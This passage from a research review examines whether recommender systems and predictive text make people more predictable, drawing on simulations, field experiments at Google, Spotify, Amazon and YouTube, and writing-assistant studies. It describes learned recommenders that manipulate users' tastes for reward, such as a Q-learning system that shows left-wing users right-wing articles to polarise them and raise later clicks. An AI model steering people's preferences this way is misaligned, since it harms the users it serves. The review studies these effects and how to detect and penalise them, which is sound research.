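An algorithm that maximises clicks gains from predictability only if it leads to more clicks. Someone who ignores everything on the platform is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. Getting people to click more can make them harder to predict. If the chance of a click rises from 10% to 30%, the platform gets three times as many clicks, but the irreducible uncertainty of each click, measured as variance, rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

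The best reply for Russell is that people can also be predictable in which item they want, and this does bring in clicks. Suppose a viewer wants politics on half their visits and cooking on the other half, and clicks only on what they want that day. The platform shows one item per visit and can't tell which topic the viewer wants, so it gets a click half the time. If the viewer comes to want politics every day, it gets a click every time. There was always something the viewer would have clicked on, so the platform gains because it no longer has to guess, not because the viewer is more willing to click.

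| Viewer | Clicks per 100 visits | Irreducible uncertainty of each click |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores everything | 0 | 0 |
| Wants politics half the time and cooking half the time | 50 | 0.25 |
| Always wants politics | 100 | 0 |
| Always happy with either | 100 | 0 |

A platform scored on accuracy would do equally well with a viewer who ignores everything and one who always wants politics. A platform scored on clicks would do much better with the politics fan, but it would do just as well with someone who always enjoys both topics. The incentive to get clicks can therefore favour broader tastes as well as narrower ones, depending on which are easier to bring about.

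Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, describe the incentive as one to make tastes "easier to satisfy", a phrase Russell also uses in his later essay. They suggest that the incentive could arise because the platform has more content for some tastes than for others, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Neither reason requires people to become more predictable. This claim is easier to defend than the one in *Human Compatible*.

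### A recommender that plans ahead

Carroll and colleagues simulated users to test whether a recommender would act on this incentive. Each user's taste and each item of content is a direction on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste and the chosen item, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

At each step, the recommender shows the user a feed with a mix of items, and the user picks one somewhat randomly, usually one close to their taste. The user then expects future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one. Their taste tends to drift toward one that would make those feeds more enjoyable, although they also give weight to their current taste. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences.

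They also made predictable users more valuable. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80° on the circle, and much less randomly near 270°. If a feed contained equal amounts of every kind of content, the paper's choice rule implies that average engagement would be about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°. Users start near 130°, which is closer to the less valuable of these two points.

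Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a long horizon. The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. The immediate-engagement recommender moved them in the same direction, but less. Under random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted toward the opposite point.

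The researchers then tried to discourage these shifts with a penalty based on what they call safe shifts, changes in taste that they trust not to be very harmful. As rough standards, they used the user's initial taste and the taste the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they call natural. The penalty compares how well the user's choices fit their current taste with how well the same choices fit each of these safe tastes. If a recommender turns a folk fan into a techno fan and then plays techno, the user's choices fit the new taste well but the old one poorly.

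| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The figures are totals over each simulated user's whole run. Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but users' choices were worse than neutral when judged by their natural tastes. The penalty kept tastes much closer to both standards. It also reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, and left it with less engagement than the myopic recommender had without any penalty. A company would have a strong commercial reason not to use the penalty.

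A real platform cannot observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 records of what simulated users saw and chose. They had to specify how people choose given their tastes, but the model learned from the records how tastes change. It overestimated how well the long-horizon recommender did by users' initial tastes, scoring it 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, and a recommender trained with the penalty on this model's simulated users also did well with the original users.

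The experiment shows that a long-horizon recommender can find and use an incentive to change people. It does not show how common such incentives are, since Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where the recommender would act on one. It also leaves out users who are predictable but worthless to the recommender, because every user has to pick an item at every step. The less random users are valuable mainly because they make better choices for themselves, so even a recommender that made no forecasts would get more engagement from them.

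The safe-shift standards are also disputed. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to treating the effect of random recommendations as natural. They argue that a recommender should learn which changes people would welcome, since someone may be glad that an app taught them to like opera. They also point out that a recommender might then change people's views about which changes are welcome.

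### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that gives up clicks early to get more later. They say that user tampering is learnable when a recommender can change people's tastes and would earn more reward by doing so. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on tastes. These definitions separate the incentive from the learned behaviour, much as Krueger and colleagues do.

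In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point for each click. There are five kinds of user, and a strongly left-wing one starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Whenever the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance can't rise above 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

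Whether showing a right-wing article to the strongly left-wing user increases total clicks depends on the length of the session. Showing the article loses 0.3 clicks on average. If 20 left-wing articles will follow, total clicks still rise as long as it raises the chance of a click on each by more than 1.5 percentage points. If only one will follow, it has to raise that chance by more than 30 points.

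The recommender learned by Q-learning. Its strategy for left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing articles to find out what the user liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles, which the user now liked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists' tastes could not change in this simulation, and the recommender gave them what they liked. It also used the three-phase strategy on users whose starting tastes were not included in training.

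The gain from tampering was small. A simple alternative, which recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as much reward. That supports the objection that current platforms have little to gain from changing people. But Q-learning learned to tamper every time the researchers retrained it, so even a small gain was enough to produce tampering. The simple alternative also influenced users, since about a third of its random articles would have come from the opposing side.

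Ashton and Franklin cite this simulation as showing that a recommender can do its job better by making users more predictable. The simulation is weak evidence for that, because the recommender is rewarded for clicks and not for accurate predictions. For the strongly left-wing user, polarisation can raise the click rate on left-wing articles to 75%, where the irreducible uncertainty is 0.19. Right-wing articles have a click rate of 10% and an uncertainty of only 0.09. A recommender scored on forecasting clicks would therefore do best to keep showing this user right-wing articles, which they rarely click.

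Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service is closer to the predictability incentive in this respect, because they trained its recommenders to predict clicks.

### Sameness when tastes never change

People can also become more alike when their tastes stay fixed and the recommender has nothing to gain from it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates communities of 100 users who each consume one new item per round. Each user would get a fixed amount of enjoyment from each item and knows most of that amount in advance. But users also favour items near the top of the recommender's list, so they choose the tenth item over the first only if it looks about six times as appealing.

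Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender:

- A popularity recommender shows everyone the items that most people have consumed.
- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to each user's past choices.
- Social filtering relies on what a user's contacts have consumed.
- Matrix factorization looks for hidden patterns in who consumed what.

The simulations also included a random recommender and an ideal one that had perfect information about what each user would enjoy. None of the four common recommenders planned ahead or gained anything from changing its users.

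To measure sameness, they paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one had consumed. If two people have each watched 50 videos and have 10 in common, the result is 10/90, or 0.11. They then subtracted the figure for the same pair under the ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes ought to make some of the same choices and only the excess is a sign of a problem.

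When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, after 50 rounds, paired users' choices became slightly more similar than the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained the recommenders every round, on data that earlier recommendations had shaped, every recommender except the random one pushed similarity above the ideal level. The gap kept growing, but users did not enjoy their choices more. Users who got less enjoyment than they would have under the ideal recommender also tended to be those whose choices had become most similar to their partner's.

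The effect also appeared in randomly chosen pairs, so it was not limited to people with similar tastes. The popularity recommender caused the most sameness, followed by matrix factorization and social filtering, which were about equal, and then content filtering.

The sameness arises because the recommenders misinterpret clicks. A user picks an item partly because it is at the top of the list, and the recommender treats the choice as evidence of taste. It then shows the item to similar users, who pick it for the same reason. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data to correct for this could both reduce sameness and increase enjoyment. If the sameness had come from giving people what they wanted, the correction should have made them enjoy their choices less.

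### Recommenders that assume tastes are fixed

Chaney and colleagues hold tastes fixed, which leaves open what happens when a recommender changes tastes without being designed to. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, a user's taste moves slightly toward every item the recommender shows, and these shifts shrink over time. The recommender is a bandit algorithm, which learns by trying items and observing the responses. It is built on the assumption that each user's taste is fixed and that responses differ from it only by random noise.

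The recommender recommends each item with a probability proportional to e^(a × expected response). The number a controls how strongly it favours items the user is predicted to like. When a is zero, it recommends at random.

For a single user, Lankireddy and colleagues show that the process can come to rest only where the recommender's estimate equals the user's taste, and the taste equals the average of the items being shown:

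taste = sum over items of (probability of showing the item × the item's attributes).

At that point the recommender predicts the user's taste accurately, but partly because it has shaped that taste. This is a kind of self-fulfilling forecast, although the recommender did not search for one.

The value of a determines where tastes end up. Suppose the only two items are a jazz song and a folk song. If a is below 2, the formula has one solution, an even mix of jazz and folk, and every user ends up there whatever they liked at first. If a is 3, a user who starts out preferring jazz typically ends up with a taste that is 93% jazz, and one who starts out preferring folk with a taste that is 93% folk. A recommender that explores a lot therefore gives everyone the same taste, while one that exploits what it has learned splits people into groups with narrow tastes.

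This is a problem for the natural tastes used in Carroll and colleagues' penalty. If people come to like whatever they see, random recommendations pull everyone toward the same average taste, so they are not neutral.

The model gives the recommender no incentive to make users more predictable. Once the recommender has learned a user's taste, its only error comes from random noise, which is the same for every taste. In the two-song example, the user's average response rises from 0.5 at the even mix to 0.87 at 93% jazz, so a company paid for engagement would earn more, but its forecasts would be no more accurate.

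With many users, the recommender's ability to tell people apart also affects their tastes. In one simulation with three users, Lankireddy and colleagues gave two of them similar but not identical descriptions. The recommender showed these two similar items, and their tastes became identical. When the researchers changed which two descriptions were similar, the users in the new pair ended up alike instead. Nothing rewarded the recommender for making users' tastes the same.

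### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Steering and an ordinary feedback loop can both narrow users' tastes, make users more alike and raise engagement, so none of these effects is good evidence for either. The two differ in how training treats the effects of a recommendation.

| | Steering | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a recommendation | It changes what the user will click on later | It changes what the user clicks on now, and perhaps what they like |
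| How training uses the effect | It credits the recommendation with the later clicks | It treats the clicks as evidence of existing tastes |
| What the recommender does next | It gives up some clicks now to get more later | It shows more of what people have clicked on |
| If tastes could not change | The behaviour would disappear | Choices could still become more alike |

A clear sign of steering would be a recommender that keeps showing someone items it has already learned they are unlikely to click on, because those items lead to more clicks later. It must have learned this already, since a bandit algorithm also shows unpromising items to learn about the user. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, such exploration could explain the first quarter of the session but not the second, because by then the recommender had found out which side the user was on.

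Their definition of exploitation also suggests a direct test: training the same recommender twice, once with users whose tastes can change and once with users whose tastes are fixed. Any difference in what it recommends to a user with the same history must come from the effect on tastes. This is easy to do in a simulation.

A commenter on the forum post asked whether training would still favour extreme political content if that content did not make people more predictable, and guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. Researchers could test for the predictability incentive specifically by making users in Carroll and colleagues' simulation equally random everywhere on the circle. If the long-horizon recommender still moved everyone to the same place, predictability could not be the reason.

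People can also change their behaviour on purpose to influence a recommender. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who do this. Their interests stay fixed during a session, but once they start on something tempting, they cannot control how long they continue. Suppose someone wants calm music while working but would listen to ten songs by a favourite singer and only four calm ones. To get the recommender to stop suggesting the singer, they have to turn the singer down more than 60% of the time. Anyone who looked only at their clicks would then think they had lost interest in the singer, although their taste had not changed.

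In Shirali's model, only users who care enough about future recommendations will make this effort. The others end up serving the recommender's goal of longer engagement. A button that let people signal their lack of interest with a little effort would make the recommender much easier to train. Shirali assumes that the recommender responds optimally to users' strategies, so the model does not show whether a real training method would learn to respond this way.

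Nobody can stop tastes from changing on a real platform, but a company could randomly assign people to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months, and then give everyone the same unpersonalised feed. If the two groups' choices still differed after a while, the recommenders had probably changed people's tastes or habits, not just what they were shown. The company could then train a new predictor separately on each group's choices from the shared feed, to test whether the long-horizon group had become easier to predict or only more likely to click.

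## Evidence from recommenders and search engines in use

A simulation can show that a recommender could make people easier to predict. To show that a real one has done so, researchers would need to give its users and similar non-users the same feed and find that the users were easier to predict. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) proposed a nearly identical experiment, but suspected that it would find no effect and thought a null result would mean little without access to a large platform's algorithm and a similar amount of data.

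The field studies that come closest to answering this question each measure one part of it: how far a platform can move people's choices, how varied those choices are, or whether people's views change.

### Why better forecasts are not enough

A platform's forecasts can improve while its users stay the same. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, list the usual reasons: a better kind of model, a better way of fitting it, and more or richer data. For example, a platform that starts recording the time of day can make better forecasts for someone who already plays jazz mostly in the mornings.

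Selection can have the same effect, because the average user becomes more predictable if erratic users leave. Forecasters can also choose what to forecast. NunoSempere's collection of real cases includes expert forecasters who learn to skip questions that hard work won't help them answer. A commenter added that a forecasting firm could build its reputation on questions that look harder than they are.

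Shmueli and Tafti focus mainly on another possibility, which they call "predict-then-modify". In their fictitious example, a company wants to sell an insurer forecasts of how much drivers will use the company's app while driving. It makes a forecast for each driver in a sample, then spends a week adjusting the notifications it sends until each driver's behaviour is close to the forecast. The insurer sees small errors and buys the forecasts. But drivers with high forecasts have become more dangerous, and the forecasts may be much worse for drivers whom the company leaves alone.

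Here the company makes its forecast first and then pushes behaviour toward it, whereas the forecaster in the coin example chose its forecast knowing how people would respond. In both cases the score improves because people's behaviour changed. The insurer could check for this by having the company forecast the behaviour of some randomly chosen drivers without trying to influence them. If those forecasts were much less accurate, the company's influence would explain the difference.

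Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do this. They quote the law professor Frank Pasquale, who worried about a Facebook service that forecast customers' loyalty to brands. He said that once companies like Facebook have made a prediction, "they have a financial interest in making it true". Pasquale's claim is about motive, and other authors have built on it without measuring anyone's predictability. *Performative Power*, a paper on how far platforms can influence people, suggests that firms may want predictable users, citing Shmueli and Tafti's theoretical analysis and a popular science book.

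### Measuring a platform's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how much a platform can change its users' behaviour through its predictions:

performative power = the largest average change in behaviour that any of the platform's available actions would cause.

To use the definition, an investigator has to choose a group of people, a set of actions the platform could take, and a behaviour to measure. These could be viewers, changes to the ranking algorithm, and weekly hours spent on political videos. If the change with the largest effect would move viewers' hours by half an hour on average, the performative power is half an hour. Increases and decreases both count, so a platform that made half its viewers watch more and the other half watch less would have power even if total hours stayed the same.

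Records of past forecasts and clicks are usually not enough to measure how much the forecasts influence clicks. People with high forecasts click more often, but that could be because the forecasts are accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that treats the forecast as one more input when modelling the outcome. It can separate influence from accuracy if the platform has added suitable randomness to its forecasts, or if the forecasts take only a few distinct values. If the forecasts vary smoothly with what the platform knows about each person, the method can fail.

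Performative power also limits what a platform can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for a predictor trained in the ordinary way on data from an earlier model,

its loss − the lowest possible loss ≤ 4 × L × performative power,

where both losses count the predictor's own influence, and L is the most that the loss can change when the behaviour changes by one unit. A platform with no power therefore gains nothing by steering. But a powerful platform may not gain much either, because moving people doesn't necessarily make them easier to predict.

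Competition can reduce this power. Hardt and colleagues model two firms that offer the same service to people who can switch freely, and in equilibrium neither firm has any power over them. In another of their models, many small firms share the users equally. As the number of firms grows, the market approaches a performatively stable predictor, which ordinary retraining can reach. If the firms colluded, they could steer all the users together and choose the performatively optimal predictor.

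A platform might also steer the people who make its content. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video site could reward creators for being consistent, which would make the popularity of their videos easier to forecast. The videos could then become more alike even if no viewer's tastes had changed.

### An experiment on search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in ordinary web searches. They recruited 85 people, who installed a browser extension. Whenever someone searched on Google, the extension hid the results page for about 40 milliseconds while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. It could leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide the advertisements or shopping boxes.

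The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 and produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. The researchers excluded each person's first four days, when knowing they were in a study might have changed their behavior.

Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. The table shows the share of its clicks that the top result lost under each change. The last four rows cover only the 3.2% of searches for which Google displayed a shopping box.

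| Change to the page | Share of the top result's clicks lost |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | 63% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place and shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, advertisements and shopping box added | 66% |

The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. But the European Commission, in its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service, had reported a similar effect for a two-place move in Britain.

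Under every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. Still, Google's own top result got more clicks in first place than its second or third result did when moved there, so the ranking also reflected what people wanted.

*Market or Markets?* (2024) describes research by Edelman and Lai on the box that Google sometimes shows for flight searches. The box increased paid clicks to travel agencies by 65% and reduced unpaid ones by 55%.

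### What this influence is worth to a predictor

These results weaken the objection that platforms have too little influence to gain from steering. In the simple model of a single forecast, an influence strength of 0.05 allows a gain of at most about 0.0006. Moving a search result down one place changes its click rate by 19 percentage points. If every search had the average click rate, that move would lower the irreducible uncertainty about whether someone will click on the result from 0.245 to 0.182, and moving it down two places would lower it to 0.134. These gains are at least a hundred times the simple model's limit.

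When two ranked results have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in one score can swap them and move many clicks at once. The simple model assumes that outcomes change smoothly with forecasts, so no single influence strength can describe these jumps.

However, the uncertainty falls because people click on the result less. A search engine scored only on how well it predicts clicks on its top result would score best by hiding that result. Advertisements show the same conflict between accuracy and usefulness. Hardt and colleagues use an earlier estimate that moving an advertisement from second place to first raises its click rate by 0.48 percentage points, from a base of about 2.3%. This 21% increase is a clear commercial gain, but it makes clicks slightly harder to predict, raising the uncertainty from about 0.023 to 0.027.

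The general limit on the gain from steering also does not settle how large the incentive is. For clicks scored by squared error, L is 1, and the search experiment shows that performative power is at least 0.19, so the limit is at least 0.76. That is too high to be useful, because always forecasting 50% already gives a loss of only 0.25. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the limit may be well above the true gain.

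More importantly, the experiment measured where people click, while the worry about predictability is mostly about how people themselves change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that rearranging the results of one search does not affect how someone behaves in the next, and they kept the changes small partly for this reason. In the European Commission's case, an experiment on Bing had ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. The design therefore gives good evidence of immediate influence, but it cannot detect gradual changes in people's tastes or habits.

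### Spotify: narrower listeners who differ more

An experiment at Spotify comes closer to measuring predictability. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, all of them saw a row of ten suggested podcasts on the app's home screen. The row looked the same and sat in the same place for everyone, and only the suggestions differed. One group saw podcasts that a neural network had chosen using their music history, and the other saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

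Personalised suggestions increased podcast streams by 28.9%, from an average of 0.077 per person to 0.099. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have streamed none.

Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening by its entropy, calculated from the share of streams in each of 13 categories, such as comedy or sport:

entropy = − sum over categories of (share × natural logarithm of share).

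Someone who plays only comedy has an entropy of 0, and someone who splits their listening equally between comedy and sport has an entropy of 0.69. If each stream belonged to one category, entropy would also be the expected log loss of a forecaster who knew the share of the person's streams in each category and predicted the category of the next one, so lower entropy would mean a more predictable listener.

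| Measure | Effect of personalised suggestions |
|---|---|
| Streams per person | +28.9% |
| Variety within a person, among those who played a podcast | −11.5% |
| Variety between people | +6.0% |

Each person therefore listened to a narrower range, while listeners became less like each other. This pattern helps a predictor that has good information about each user. Measuring only how alike listeners were would not have revealed the narrowing, and might even have suggested that the recommender had broadened what each person listened to.

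The drop in entropy is not clear evidence of greater predictability. The personalised suggestions brought in many new listeners, and someone who has played a single podcast has had little chance to show varied tastes. To allow for this, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group. Their entropy also fell, by 0.07. But nearly a third of podcasts had more than one category tag, and the researchers divided each stream of these podcasts among the tags. Someone who played only one podcast, tagged as both comedy and sport, would therefore have an entropy of 0.69. As Holtz and colleagues acknowledge, part of the fall could come from people playing podcasts with fewer tags.

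The recommender also could not learn to steer people, because Spotify chose the suggestions before the experiment began and did not update them. Any narrowing came from showing people podcasts that matched their existing tastes, without training on how people changed.

In parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, streams also rose by 10.5%, and among people who streamed, each person's listening was 3.3% less varied. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations may affect people's preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast on the home screen and later returned to it through search or their library. The row of suggestions disappeared once someone had played or followed any podcast, so they could not have used it to find the next episode.

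Results from other experiments vary. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left the variety of each person's choices unchanged or increased it, but made people's choices more alike. An experiment by Claussen and colleagues on a news site agreed with the Spotify result about individuals, and found that their choices also narrowed in parts of the site that were not personalised. The algorithms, products and measures all differed, so it would be a mistake to expect recommenders in general to either increase or reduce variety.

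### Amazon: is it harder to change your mind?

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) uses Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to follow tastes over years, which two-week experiments cannot do. It tests Shoshana Zuboff's theory, from *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, that competition to predict people eventually leads companies to shape their behaviour. If the theory is right, Rystrøm reasoned, it should have become harder for Amazon's customers to change their preferences.

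He used a measure called barrier to exit, which researchers had developed for a film recommendation site. It works in three steps:

1. For each kind of book, such as thrillers, multiply each of a customer's ratings by how closely that book fits the category, and add up the results for each period. This total stands for the customer's preference.
2. Calculate the customer's normal range from recent periods, as the average plus or minus two standard deviations.
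3. When the preference goes from above this range to below it, add up the preferences from the periods in between. The sum is the barrier to exit.

A customer has a high barrier if they keep rating thrillers for a long time after an unusually enthusiastic period and only then drop them. A customer who drops thrillers at once, or whose preference never falls that far, has no barrier.

After allowing for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades. The trend in these data was far too strong to be due to chance. But the data covered only about 50,000 customers, roughly 0.1% of the total by his count, because the measure requires people who rate many books and whose preferences change.

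A rising barrier is weak evidence that Amazon made its customers more predictable. Rystrøm had no comparison group of similar readers who didn't see Amazon's recommendations, and he could not observe the recommendations. Amazon learns mainly from what people browse and buy, whereas he had only public ratings. The number of customers also grew enormously, so the early years have few observations, and later customers may be different kinds of readers from the early ones.

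The formula can produce a trend by itself. If everyone rated every book a tenth higher, the normal ranges would move up too, and the barrier would rise by a tenth without anyone finding it harder to change. Rystrøm accepts that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. Even with a perfect measure of how slowly tastes change, researchers could not tell why Amazon's system had that effect, since either a learned strategy or an ordinary feedback loop could produce it.

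Rystrøm discusses a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, saw a slightly narrower range of films over time. The range narrowed less for people who followed the site's recommendations than for those who did not. Without that comparison, it would have been natural to blame the recommender for the narrowing.

### YouTube: bots and balanced recommendations

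Russell's argument made the case of political videos famous. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts to find out what people would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube. The bots first watched the same videos as real users. Some then kept copying those users, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations.

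On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than those that copied real people. The difference was largest for bots that had copied heavy viewers of partisan videos. If such viewers are easier to predict, as Russell claims, the recommender was moving these bots away from the most predictable viewing habits.

The researchers also had bots with a partisan history switch to moderate videos. YouTube's sidebar stopped favouring partisan content after about 30 videos, although the home page adjusted more slowly. This experiment directly tests how quickly a recommender responds to a change in behaviour. Researchers using barrier to exit can only infer this from ratings. But bots have no tastes to change, so the study shows what YouTube offers people but not how its recommendations affect them.

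Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied that second question in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. The researchers recommended a balanced choice of political videos to some people and a slanted one to others. They found no consistent effect on people's views about policy.

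This is good evidence against large, rapid changes in political views. It is weaker evidence about predictability, because someone can become a more regular viewer without changing their opinions. Liu and colleagues also warn that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

### Slow change and the value of variety

All the short experiments may understate the gain from steering, because tastes change slowly. In Tsoy and colleagues' model of repeated forecasts, the gain grows from 0.0001 in a single round to 0.003 per round, 27 times as much but still small. This assumes an event with a 70% chance, an influence strength of 0.05 and habits that carry 80% of each shift over to the next round.

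Whether a two-week experiment would miss this depends on how long a round lasts. In the model, about three-quarters of the eventual change arrives within five rounds. Two weeks is plenty if habits carry over from day to day, but if they carry over from month to month, the experiment would end before most of the change had happened. So the reply is a good reason to run longer experiments, but it isn't evidence that they would find anything.

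Commenting on the post, zdgroff doubted that slow changes in someone's tastes would influence an algorithm much, because each of the many videos needed to produce them also earns clicks directly. This argument is less convincing when a recommender has to give up clicks at first, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

Another commenter, Flodorner, pointed out that Facebook had tried using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send, but said its paper didn't make clear whether a method without planning would have worked as well.

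A company that plans ahead may also want its users to have broader tastes. Holtz and colleagues cite a study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, which found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying. Those whose listening became more varied achieved this by relying less on algorithmic recommendations. If variety keeps users subscribed, a recommender that maximised this week's clicks could lose subscribers over the next year, and a company that plans ahead would deliberately add unfamiliar music. The study was observational, however, so enthusiasm for music might explain both the varied listening and the loyalty.

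Varied listening can still be predictable, but when the company recommends music people have never heard, its forecasts are less accurate in the short term because it cannot know how listeners will respond.

### Cases outside recommender systems

Apart from surnames, NunoSempere's collection offers little evidence of forced predictability, and several of its examples suggest the opposite. In 2014, a widely reported forecast warned of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the epidemic. The forecast helped bring about an international response, and cases stayed far below that number.

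In 2017, some traders on PredictIt, a political prediction market, appear to have published a fake poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading a race for the US Senate. The price of a bet on his opponent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before partly recovering. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have profited from the price swing, so the market rewarded making prices less reliable.

One reader offered the Black-Scholes model, a formula for stock option prices published in 1973, as a better example of a model that made its subject more predictable. According to this reader, option prices were almost random before traders had the formula and moved toward it afterward. Another reader passed on a possibly apocryphal story that prices had already roughly matched the theory. Even if the first account is right, traders had their own reasons to use the formula, and no training process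 rewarded the model for moving prices toward it.

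## Experiments on people who write with AI assistants

A phone keyboard that predicts the next word can also influence which word the writer chooses, because the writer can accept its suggestion with one tap. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) tested whether such suggestions make people's writing easier to predict. Most later experiments on writing assistants instead measure how similar people's texts are to each other.

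### Captions that became easier to predict

In the experiment, 109 people each captioned 12 photographs on their own phones or tablets. They wrote four captions with a keyboard that always showed three suggested words, four with one that never did, and four with one that showed them only when its language model was fairly confident. They were told to write specific and accurate captions and were promised a bonus for the best ones.

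Arnold and colleagues called a word predictable if it was among the model's top three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every finished caption, including those people wrote without seeing suggestions, so the measure depends on the text and not on how people entered it.

| Keyboard | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Share predictable |
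|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 7.93 | 6.69 | 55% |
| Only confident suggestions | 7.53 | 5.83 | 57% |
| Constant suggestions | 8.31 | 5.55 | 61% |

With constant suggestions, people wrote about one fewer unpredictable word per caption. The increase in predictable words was small enough to be due to chance, so captions became more predictable mainly because people left things out. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see the suggestion "tennis" and skip "green". In 69% of captions written without suggestions, there was at least one place where the keyboard would have suggested the word after the one the writer typed next. People may also have replaced unusual words with common ones, such as "hitter" with "man".

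A wish to save effort doesn't fully explain the result, because people wrote their longest captions without suggestions, when typing takes the most effort.

Arnold and colleagues had trained the model on an existing collection of captions, so it was not rewarded for changing what people wrote. It also couldn't take the photograph into account. Its suggestions were the most likely next words, so anyone who followed them wrote more predictably.

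The experiment covered only short factual descriptions, and participants could probably tell that the researchers were interested in the suggestions. Arnold and colleagues do not claim that commercial keyboards have an equally large effect. They also used the same model to make the suggestions and to measure predictability, so the captions may have become easier to predict only for that model.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026), a newer comparison, avoids the last problem. It had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives, then measured how predictable the texts were to GPT-2, an older language model that took no part in the rewriting. The measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model is less certain about each next word. The originals averaged 22.8. Rewriting lowered this to 17.7 with GPT-5.4 (a fall of roughly 8% in log loss), 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

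Both studies found that the rewritten text was more predictable, although the size of the effect depended heavily on the system. But the AI systems produced the rewrites, so the studies show how an assistant changes a text it is given, not whether the person's own writing later becomes more predictable.

### Stories and essays that became more alike

Chatbots can supply whole ideas as well as the next word. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some had no AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Most who could ask for an idea did. Separate readers rated stories by people allowed up to five ideas as 8.1% more novel than stories by people without AI, and 9.0% more useful, meaning more suitable for their audience and for publication.

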